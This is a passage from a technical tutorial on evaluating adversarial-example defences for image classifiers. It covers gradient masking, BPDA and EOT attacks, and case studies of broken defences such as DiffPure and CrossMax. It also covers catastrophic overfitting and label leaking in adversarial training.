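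Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. One gave the attack the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected the mistake on images the model already misclassified. The planted test cannot catch this error because its two-class model always classifies the original image correctly. The other was the evaluation of feature scatter, where the test was too easy because the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time.

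Four of the stronger attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted. The adversarial examples they found are still valid, but a better attack might find more.

### What a passed test proves

If an unbounded attack fails, or an attack cannot find a planted example in a test of reasonable difficulty, the evaluator should not trust the robustness figure that attack produced. Passing a test rules out only the faults that the test can detect. An attack that finds planted examples can get useful information through most of the network, but the real classifier's errors may be harder to find.

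Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that completely ineffective defences could satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest known defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not. Gomes objects that most checks give a yes or no answer and do not measure how much masking there is. This matters when a defence combines some real robustness with some masking.

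### A defence paper from 2026

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose a module called A3 for adversarially trained classifiers. It multiplies groups of signals inside the network by factors between 0 and 1. They argue from three checks on CIFAR-10 that A3 does not rely on obfuscated gradients:

- Accuracy falls as they increase PGD from 1 to 200 steps.
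- Accuracy falls as they increase ε from 2/255 to 64/255.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is weaker than the other three attacks in AutoAttack.

These checks make a complete failure of the gradients unlikely, but they are not a good test of PGD. The comparison with Square Attack involves APGD and FAB, while both sweeps use ordinary PGD. The sweep over ε also stops at about half the budget an attacker would need to turn any image grey.

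Other results in the same paper suggest that PGD does work badly against A3. Gonçalves and colleagues tested a network trained with A3, with the module switched on and off, and compared it with a network trained without A3. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | C&W, 30 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without A3 | 47.5% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
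| Trained with A3, module off | 48.9% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 57.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

Switching the module on raises accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD, but by only 0.7 under C&W and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under PGD therefore seems to come from the module weakening PGD. Gonçalves and colleagues cite the consistent gap between the PGD curves with and without A3 as evidence against masking, but a module that weakens PGD at every setting would also produce this gap.

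The defence still has a 3.0-point advantage under AutoAttack. About 2.4 of those points remain when the module is off, so A3 may help mainly by changing what the network learns in training.

Gonçalves and colleagues made the module differentiable to reduce the risk of obfuscated gradients. A differentiable function can still have a gradient that is almost useless. To decide how to scale each group of signals, A3 calculates a mask value

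$$m=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z+g)/0.1}}$$

where *z* is a learned score and *g* is random noise. The slope of *m* is 2.5 when *z* + *g* is 0, but only about 0.0005 when *z* + *g* is 1. An attacker then learns very little about how to change the mask. This may not be what weakens PGD, because gradients also pass through the signals that the mask multiplies. The noise is worth checking as well. If it stays on during testing, the attacks should average over it, and an evaluator can find out by running the same image through the network twice.

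Gonçalves and colleagues do not report a random search, an unbounded attack or a planted-example test. The planted-example test would be particularly useful because it could show whether PGD can find known errors with the module switched on. The 47.3% under AutoAttack is the best available estimate, but it is an upper limit, and an attack designed to get around the mask might lower it.

### From symptom to next experiment

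| Symptom | Likely cause | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is exactly zero, or its calculation fails | A saturated loss or an operation without a useful derivative | Attack the logits; if that fails, approximate the operation |
| The same image gives a different loss each time | Randomness in the defence | Fix the random draw and confirm that the attack works, then average over many draws |
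| FGSM beats PGD | PGD is stuck on a local peak, has a bad step size or returns the last image | Plot the loss at each step, add restarts and keep the best image |
| A black-box attack beats the white-box attack | Masked gradients or too little effort on the white-box attack | Give PGD more steps and another loss, and start it from the images that the black-box attack found |
| An unbounded attack fails on some images | Zero gradients, an unsuitable loss or steps that are too short | Check how far the steps can reach, then change the loss |
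| Random noise finds errors that PGD misses | Masked gradients, or lucky draws on a randomised model | Classify the noisy images again with fresh draws, then start PGD from those that still work |
| Success barely rises with ε | The attack does not use the larger budget, or success is already near 100% | Increase the step size with ε and continue from the images found at smaller budgets |
| Accuracy is much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack | PGD's loss or step size does not suit the defence | Run AutoAttack's four attacks separately, and repeat PGD with the defence component switched off |
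| The attack misses planted examples | A weak attack or a test that is too hard | Make the test easier, and compare the attack with random search and a stronger attack |
| No warning sign appears, but accuracy is surprisingly high | Real robustness or a fault that the tests do not cover | Design an attack for this particular defence |

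## Building an attack adapted to the defence

When a standard attack fails, or succeeds suspiciously rarely, the evaluator has to design one for the defence at hand. Carlini and colleagues advise asking why the defence might stop existing attacks, and changing the attack accordingly. The work takes four steps:

1. List every operation between the input and the answer, including random draws and any check that rejects suspicious images. The code is the best guide to this.
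2. Find the operation that stops the standard attack, for example by switching off one part at a time until the attack starts to work.
3. Replace that operation with one that is easier to attack, or average over it if it is random. Leave the rest of the defence alone.
4. Save the resulting images, run them through the untouched defence and count only the errors it makes there.

Because the last step checks the results against the real defence, the evaluator can use crude approximations in the third step. A bad approximation can make the attack miss adversarial examples, but it can't produce false ones.

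### A stand-in for the backward pass

Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes the output from the image, and the backward pass multiplies derivatives from the loss back to the pixels. An operation with a derivative of zero blocks the gradient in the backward pass but leaves the forward pass unaffected.

Athalye and colleagues therefore keep the real operation in the forward pass and put a smooth substitute in the backward pass. They call the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a filter *g* changes images only slightly, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input and has a derivative of 1. For a network *f* and an image *x̂*, the approximation is

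$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker filters the image, computes the unprotected network's gradient at the filtered image, and uses that gradient to change the unfiltered image.

A filter that rounds each pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels (0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255) changes a value of 100 to 102, as it does every other whole number from 94 to 110. The filter's true derivative at 100 is zero, so ordinary PGD leaves the pixel where it started. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient at 102. If the loss there rises as the pixel value falls, PGD with ε = 8 and a step size of 2 moves the value to 98, 96, 94 and then 92. The first three steps have no effect on the rounded value, but the fourth lowers it from 102 to 85, so the network receives a change of 17 although the attacker changed the pixel by only 8.

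If the gradient had pointed upwards, the value would have risen to 108, the filter would still have returned 102, and that pixel would have contributed nothing to the attack. But 240 of the 256 possible pixel values lie within 8 of a value that rounds to a different level, so the attacker has plenty of other pixels.

BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients because each step is slightly wrong. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the substitute in both passes, but this was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. In the rounding example, such an attack would count the move from 100 to 98 as progress, although it would make no difference to the real network.

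The identity function does not suit every operation. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. On CIFAR-10, the developers' own attack had reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA reduced it to 1% at half that ε and to 0% at the full value.

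### Averaging over randomness

For a defence that applies a random transformation *t* to each image, the attacker wants to raise the average loss over all the transformations it might draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

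The attacker draws *n* transformations at each step, averages their gradients and moves the image once. Suppose the loss has an average slope of 1 for some pixel, and the slopes from single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. One draw then gives the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.5 and gives the right sign 98% of the time.

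The attack should use new random draws at every step. One ImageNet defence randomly resized each image and added a random border. Its developers attacked a small, fixed set of these patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on images that the model had originally classified correctly. They considered attacking a larger set computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. Using EOT, they reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image on all ten draws.

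### Changing the variable

Some defences run a long search *g* to clean each image before passing it to the classifier *f*, and gradients vanish or explode when backpropagated through *g*. The attacker can avoid this by considering only images that *g* leaves unchanged. If a function *h* produces such images, then *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*) for every *z*, so the attacker can set *x* = *h*(*z*) and adjust *z* using gradients of *f*(*h*(*z*)).

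Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, has a generator *G* that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a picture of a digit. For each input, it searches for the *z* whose picture is closest and classifies that picture. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by solving

$$\min_z\ \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2+c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the image close to the original, *x*. The second term is small when the classifier makes an error. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. Each gradient passes through the generator only once. The attack found an adversarial example for every image, with changes about 1.4 times as large as those that fooled the undefended classifier.

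However, this result assumes that Defense-GAN always finds the closest picture. The real search is approximate and replaces the attacker's picture with a slightly different one, so the attack failed on the actual defence. An evaluator who had not tested the attack there would have reported 0% accuracy. A separate BPDA attack on the actual defence reduced accuracy to 55%.

### The 2018 case study

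Athalye and colleagues used these repairs on the seven ICLR 2018 defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, circumventing six fully and Defense-GAN partly. The table gives accuracy for each defence without adversarial training. The perturbation budget is ε = 0.031 under ℓ∞, except for the input transformations and Defense-GAN, which have ℓ2 limits.

| Defence | What stopped the standard attack | Successful attack | Accuracy left |
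|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Jumps in the encoded values | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Operations without useful derivatives, some of them random | BPDA, EOT or both | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | A search for nearest neighbours | High-confidence adversarial examples, computed without the detector | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random removal of signals inside the network | EOT with 10 draws | 0% |
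| Random resizing and padding | Random transformation of the image | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long cleaning procedure | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | A long search for the closest picture | BPDA | 55% |

The detector took the least work to attack. Its developers, who had not proposed it as a defence, had tried and failed to attack it by adding its score to the loss. The score depends on which neighbours are nearest, and the gradient doesn't capture how those neighbours change as the image is altered. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and altered images to make the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. The detector accepted 97% of these images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

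The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what its developers had claimed. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy under attack from about 50% to 30%, probably because the encoding's developers had trained the network on images from their own, weaker attack.

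### The 2020 case study

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of developers testing their defences with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and found much stronger attacks on all of them. Most of these defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks, although at least three of the papers contained no explicit adaptive test.

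Tramèr and colleagues published results for every defence they selected, and their attacks succeeded against all 13. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give the failure rate for all defences of the time. They needed no new attack techniques. A common mistake in the defences' original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack on an older defence without changing it to suit the new one.

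Tramèr and colleagues mainly advise staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent with a suitable loss, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails. One of the 13 defences combined several networks that its developers had trained to produce different outputs for the same input. Tramèr and colleagues started with the developers' ten-step attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 and changed one thing at a time.

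| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs for each image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that different attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 iterations made no difference, so it had converged at 10%, even though an adversarial example existed for every image. The attack that found the rest starts instead from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

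The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always indicates a stronger attack. Suppose three networks vote between two classes, and their probabilities for the correct class are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.55. The average is 0.38, so a loss computed from the average indicates a successful attack, but the correct class still wins the vote by two to one. Even a search that finds the highest possible loss could therefore end at an image that the defence classifies correctly.

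Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used this inconsistent loss against a defence with a majority vote, because it was the simplest to try. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, so they did not look for a better loss. An attack with an inconsistent loss can still find real adversarial examples. The loss becomes a problem when the attack fails and the evaluator takes that as evidence of robustness.

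The choice of loss matters even more with detectors. One defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image if its logits shifted in an unusual way. PGD produces images with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images that noise easily disturbs, and the detector can spot both. The developers had combined PGD with EOT, with little success. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised

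$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

where *z* gives the logits and *x_t* is an ordinary image from another class. The altered image then resembles an ordinary one in both its label and its confidence. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images in its simpler version, compared with the 71% that the developers had claimed. When they averaged this loss over the random noise, the detector caught none.

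Averaging can also help against a defence without randomness. For example, k-Winners-Take-All has a loss that jumps when the image changes by a tiny amount. At each of 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to estimate the general slope underneath the jumps. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

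*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) breaks existing adaptive attacks into reusable components and searches for a good combination for each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, its program produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the others. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks too strong. But a search over known components can fail against a defence that needs a new one, so the search is a useful addition to the evaluator's own analysis, not a replacement for it.

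### Worked example: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. It makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and feeds them into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each produce a set of logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines them:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
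2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, return the third-highest score across the layers.

The aim is to stop one badly fooled layer from deciding the answer.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original evaluation was reliable. In the planted-example test from Zimmermann and colleagues, the original attack found only 60% of the planted examples, so it was too weak to show whether the defence worked.

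A plot of the loss around an image showed a surface full of spikes. Fixing the random draws made it much smoother, so randomness was one cause of the trouble. A large false peak remained, which suggested a second cause in the deterministic part of the defence.

The table shows accuracy at each stage of building the attack. All the attacks have a budget of 8/255, and each row after PGD adds to the attack in the row before.

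| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that ordinary PGD beat AutoAttack. They suggest that PGD's many steps help it cope with the defence's randomness. The defence makes new random draws at every step, so errors in individual steps can partly cancel out over a long run.

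The attackers replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' logits and attacked that simplified model. Its accuracy was lower, which could mean either that CrossMax masked the gradients or that it made the network more robust. They then ran the adversarial images from this attack through the original defence. Accuracy fell by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10, so CrossMax had been keeping attacks from finding adversarial examples that the full defence also misclassified.

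CrossMax's third step probably explains much of the masking. Suppose five layers give a class scores of 0, −1.0, −1.1, −1.2 and −4. The rule returns the third-highest score, −1.1, and the gradient comes mainly from the layer with that score. If the attack raises that layer's score to −0.9, the third-highest score becomes −1.0, which comes from a different layer. The attack has to keep changing direction, whereas a plain average lets it work on all five layers at once.

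Averaging over the defence's randomness with EOT lowered accuracy by another 5.1 points on CIFAR-10. The defence is highly random, but the 500-step attack had already overcome some of that randomness, which left less for EOT to gain. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the evaluator adds the changes.

Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random draws per step, or up to 40,000 gradient calculations per image. They also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that compares logits directly. Accuracy fell by 16.2 points, but they do not report how much each change contributed.

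In a separate test, APGD showed no consistent improvement beyond 100 draws per step. This is expected from averaging, because the noise in the gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so going from 100 to 400 takes four times the computation and only halves the noise. The test used just 32 images, so each image changes the accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and a small improvement could easily go unnoticed. A stronger attack was also still possible after the results levelled off in this one setting, since APGD with 100 draws left 16.4% accuracy and the tuned PGD attack left 11.3%.

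The main results come from 100 images, so the sampling error on 11.3% is about 6 points either way, which is small compared with the 50-point gap from the AutoAttack result. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with the developers' public code. They could not test the larger, adversarially trained versions, for which the developers had reported higher figures, because those models had not been released.

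### An error in the attack

The first version of this evaluation ran several attack stages in a row and mistakenly measured each stage's 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. A pixel value of 100 could therefore reach 108 after one stage, 116 after two and 180 after ten. Some perturbations were ten times larger than the defence's threat model allowed. Fort found the mistake, and the 2025 revision corrects the attack and the claims that depended on it.

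A weak attack overstates a defence's robustness, but this bug did the opposite. To guard against it, the corrected PGD attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate script loads them and tests them on the original defence. This script should share no code with the attack. For every image, it should check that:

- each pixel value is within ε of the original image from the dataset and within the valid range;
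- the label is the one in the dataset;
- the untouched defence misclassifies the image, on fresh draws if the defence is random.

### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure, a defence that uses one, adds random noise to the input to drown out any adversarial change, then runs the diffusion model to recover a clean image for the classifier. The noisy image is

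$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where *ϵ* is random noise (and has nothing to do with the budget ε). A smaller α means more noise.

The denoising takes many steps, and computing a gradient through all of them in the ordinary way needs too much memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most developers of such defences therefore treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack. The attacker can still compute the exact gradient, though it takes longer, by storing the image after each denoising step and then working backwards, recomputing one step at a time.

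Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in earlier programs that computed gradients through diffusion-based defences. Some attacks averaged over too few random draws. Rounding errors could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, and some programs did not reuse the same random noise in both. Others left out part of the gradient when the defence used the original image during denoising. One program implemented a published approximation incorrectly.

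They corrected these faults and first repeated the usual test, which cleans each attacked image once and then classifies it. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.1%, compared with 62.1% under the best earlier attack. They then cleaned each image ten times and scored the results in two ways. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 on 256 images.

| Attack on DiffPure | All ten answers must be correct | Majority vote of ten |
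|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| *DiffAttack*, earlier gradient code | 33.8% | Not reported |
| *DiffAttack*, corrected gradient code | 15.6% | 39.5% |
| Standard attack, corrected gradient code | 17.2% | 39.5% |

Under the majority vote, BPDA overestimates accuracy by about 33 points compared with exact gradients. BPDA is useful when an operation has no usable derivative, but it is a poor substitute for the real gradient when the attacker can compute it.

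The method in the third and fourth rows comes from *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss on the partly denoised images and reports large gains over existing attacks. With correct gradients, the method was no better than the standard attack under the majority vote, and in one ImageNet test it left accuracy 9.4 points higher than the standard attack did. This supports the advice to keep attacks simple. *ADBM* (2024) also describes earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient, and uses plain PGD with full gradients, many random draws and many iterations.

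Kassis and colleagues call a single random trial per image statistically invalid, and they are right for any one image. If an image fools the defence on 30% of draws, one trial will probably miss it. Over 256 images, however, single trials give a fair estimate of the average success of an attacker who gets only one try, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. They seriously underestimate the success of an attacker who can resubmit the image.

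In the column that requires ten correct answers, some of the attack's successes may owe little to the perturbation. Kassis and colleagues checked ten draws at each attack step and stopped at the first success, which gave the attack up to 1,000 chances of a lucky draw over 100 steps. Luck affects the majority vote much less, so its 39.5% is the better guide to the perturbations' effect.

An attack that lacks part of the gradient can miss nearly all of a defence's weakness. MimicDiffusion, a later defence, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The input affects the answer only through this guidance, and standard software does not compute gradients through it by default. The developers reported 92.7% robust accuracy, but Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and measured 25.8% under a majority vote of 128.

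They also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily hide. It reduced DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%. This attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the largest pixel change, so the 3% applies to a different threat model and does not replace the 39.5% at 8/255.

### When to stop

The evaluator can stop once the defended network is no more accurate under attack than the same network without the defence. One defence in the 2020 study blended each image with other randomly chosen images before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network alone. They stopped there because the blending was adding little accuracy.

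If accuracy stays well above that baseline, the evaluator should keep going until several kinds of extra effort make no difference, such as doubling the iterations and the random draws, changing the loss, trying another substitute for the difficult operation, and starting from images that other attacks found. The final attack should also find planted adversarial examples. A fixed limit on computing time is a poor reason to stop, since slowing each attack does not make a defence more robust. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to restrict an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations.

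An adaptive attack that still fails gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and some evidence that the true value is not far below it. That evidence is stronger the harder people have tried to break the defence. Researchers have attacked adversarial training for years, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, though it lowers clean accuracy and gives little protection outside the threat model used in training. A new defence that has survived one attack by its own developers has much weaker support, especially if it resembles defences that others have broken. Developers can strengthen the case by publishing their code and the attacks that failed, so that the next evaluator doesn't have to start again.

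The result also applies only to the version of the defence that the evaluator attacked. A larger filter or more noise may stop the attack for a new reason, so the evaluator has to adapt the attack again at each defence strength.

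## Strengthening a defence through training or noise

A sweep of defence strength is fair only if the evaluator treats every setting as a new defence. That means retraining the network or resetting the noise at each strength, attacking each version from scratch, and reporting clean accuracy beside robust accuracy. Each setting also needs several training runs, because runs that differ only in their random starting point can end with very different robustness.

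### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training makes the worst-case loss the quantity that training minimises. In the notation of de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack returns. For each batch of images, the training program:

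1. attacks the images, using the network's current weights θ;
2. computes the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels;
3. changes the weights to lower that loss.

The program has to approximate the inner maximum, just as an evaluator does. Ten steps of PGD work well but, according to de Jorge and colleagues, take ten times as much computation as a one-step method. Many researchers have therefore tried to make a single step work.

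### One change in training budget, two outcomes

De Jorge and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at three training budgets and tested every version at ε = 8/255, using PGD with 50 iterations and ten restarts. Three of their one-step methods are:

- **RS-FGSM**, which starts from a random point within the budget, takes one FGSM step and clips the result to the budget.
- **GradAlign**, which takes a plain FGSM step but adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradient changes direction within the budget.
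- **N-FGSM**, which adds random noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and does not clip.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 81.9% / 48.1% | 73.3% / 50.6% | 61.3% / 46.7% |
| N-FGSM | 80.6% / 48.1% | 71.5% / 50.2% | 63.2% / 46.5% |
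| RS-FGSM | 84.1% / 46.1% | 65.2% / 0.0% | 76.7% / 0.0% |

Raising the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 12/255 increased GradAlign's robust accuracy from 48.14% to 50.6% but reduced its clean accuracy from 81.9% to 73.29%. At 16/255, both accuracies were lower than at 12/255. Yet the attack success rate among images classified correctly before the attack fell with each increase in the budget, from 41% to 31% to 24%.

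The loss of clean accuracy is certain, but PGD alone is too weak to show where robust accuracy peaks. GradAlign networks trained and tested at 8/255 kept 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, four points lower than under PGD. That gap exceeds the 2.5-point gain from the larger training budget.

The same increase reduced the accuracy of the RS-FGSM-trained network under PGD from 46.08% to 0%. A stronger attack could not lower it further, because the network already misclassified every test image.

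A fourth method, "free" adversarial training, averaged 32.4% when trained at 12/255, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points over its three runs. Two runs near 49% and one at zero would give these figures. The average is therefore probably not close to the result of any single run, and an evaluator should report the runs separately.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers call the collapse of RS-FGSM catastrophic overfitting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define it as a sudden rise in accuracy under the attack used in training, together with a sudden fall under a stronger attack. When they trained a network with FGSM at 8/255, it happened around the 13th pass through the training data. The collapse unfolds as follows:

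1. Early in training, the loss is close to linear within the budget, so FGSM lands near the worst image. Training on these images improves accuracy under both FGSM and PGD.
2. The training loss depends only on the network's answer at the end of the full FGSM step. Training can lower it by bending the loss surface so that this one point becomes harmless.
3. The loss is now far from linear. The gradient at the clean image leads over a peak and down to the harmless point. Accuracy under FGSM jumps, and the training images no longer expose the network's real errors.
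4. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop on the peak, so accuracy under PGD falls to zero.

FGSM therefore overshoots errors that lie closer to the image. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw this when they plotted the boundaries between classes. After the collapse, small FGSM steps fooled the network more effectively than the full step.

The cause of the collapse is less clear. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) links it to "abnormal adversarial examples", which are training images that the one-step attack has altered without misleading the network. These images appear around the onset of the collapse, and suppressing them prevents it, which is stronger evidence of a causal role than the timing alone. However, N-FGSM also prevents the collapse without singling out such images, so they may not be the only explanation.

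The budget at which a network collapses also depends on its design. FGSM training at 8/255 left the 18-layer network with no robust accuracy but left VGG-16, an older type of network, with 44.0%. VGG-16 collapsed at 10/255. Success on one network is therefore weak evidence that the same training will work on another.

### Comparing the remedies

De Jorge and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on networks trained and tested at the same budget. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

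| Method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.6% / 66.0% | 85.2% / 54.0% | 86.6% / 0.0% | 78.5% / 0.0% | 75.9% / 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 88.6% / 65.7% | 85.2% / 54.0% | 81.7% / 44.1% | 73.5% / 28.7% | 61.7% / 18.4% |
| N-FGSM | 88.4% / 66.1% | 84.6% / 53.9% | 80.4% / 44.4% | 71.0% / 30.5% | 62.9% / 19.0% |

Both the defence and the attack grow stronger from left to right, so the falling accuracies do not show that more training does harm. Methods can be compared fairly only within a column. Up to 6/255, plain FGSM is as good as either remedy. At 8/255 it collapses, yet its clean accuracy rises from 85.2% to 86.6%, although a larger training budget normally lowers clean accuracy. A developer who monitored only clean accuracy would therefore mistake the collapse for an improvement.

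GradAlign and N-FGSM both prevent the collapse at every budget in the table. At 12/255, N-FGSM has 1.8 points more robust accuracy than GradAlign and 2.4 points less clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy at 16/255 varies by more than a point between runs, so the small lead there is weak evidence of a real difference. N-FGSM's clearest advantage is that it takes a third as much compute to train.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli try to prevent collapse by not clipping RS-FGSM's images to the budget. At 8/255 this raised robust accuracy under PGD from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the method then worked up to 11/255. Training with two PGD steps does not reliably prevent collapse, since de Jorge and colleagues saw networks trained this way collapse at larger budgets too.

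Tuning these methods can bring them close to collapse. N-FGSM reached 49.68% robust accuracy at 8/255 with noise equal to the budget and an FGSM step 1.25 times the budget, better than with its default settings. A step of 1.5 times the budget reduced accuracy to zero. A developer who searches for the highest robust accuracy may well choose a setting just short of collapse, so it is worth training several times with that setting before trusting it.

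### Label leaking

A network trained on one-step attacks can also seem to do better under attack than on clean images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 on batches in which half the images were adversarial. They trained one version with FGSM, which needs the correct label to compute the loss, and another with a one-step attack towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, which doesn't need that label. They tested each version with the attack used to train it. The attack budgets are in steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

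| Attack used for training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network's accuracy was up to 12 points higher under FGSM than on clean images, although clean accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that uses the true label but misclassifies it after an attack that does not.

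Their explanation is that FGSM makes a simple, predictable change that depends on the label, and the network learns to recognise it. Suppose FGSM brightens one corner of an image when the true label is "cat" and darkens it when the label is "dog". The network could then classify the image from that corner alone. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their changes are more varied and harder to predict.

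Label leaking can go unnoticed when the attack also causes many errors. Kurakin and colleagues went back to an older network for handwritten digits and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The leaking had gone unnoticed because the network's accuracy under attack was still below its clean accuracy.

They recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. This removes the leak, but the attack may then correct some of the network's errors, as happened in one evaluation that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. It is safer to count images the network misclassifies without an attack as failures and attack only the rest, which keeps the measured robust accuracy at or below clean accuracy.

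Even the results without label leaking greatly overstate robustness. A network from a similar training run with the single-step least-likely-class attack resisted single-step attacks but little else. An iterative version of the same attack reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 16, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

### The TRADES loss

TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an explicit setting for the balance between accuracy and robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin by splitting the robust error into two parts:

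$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

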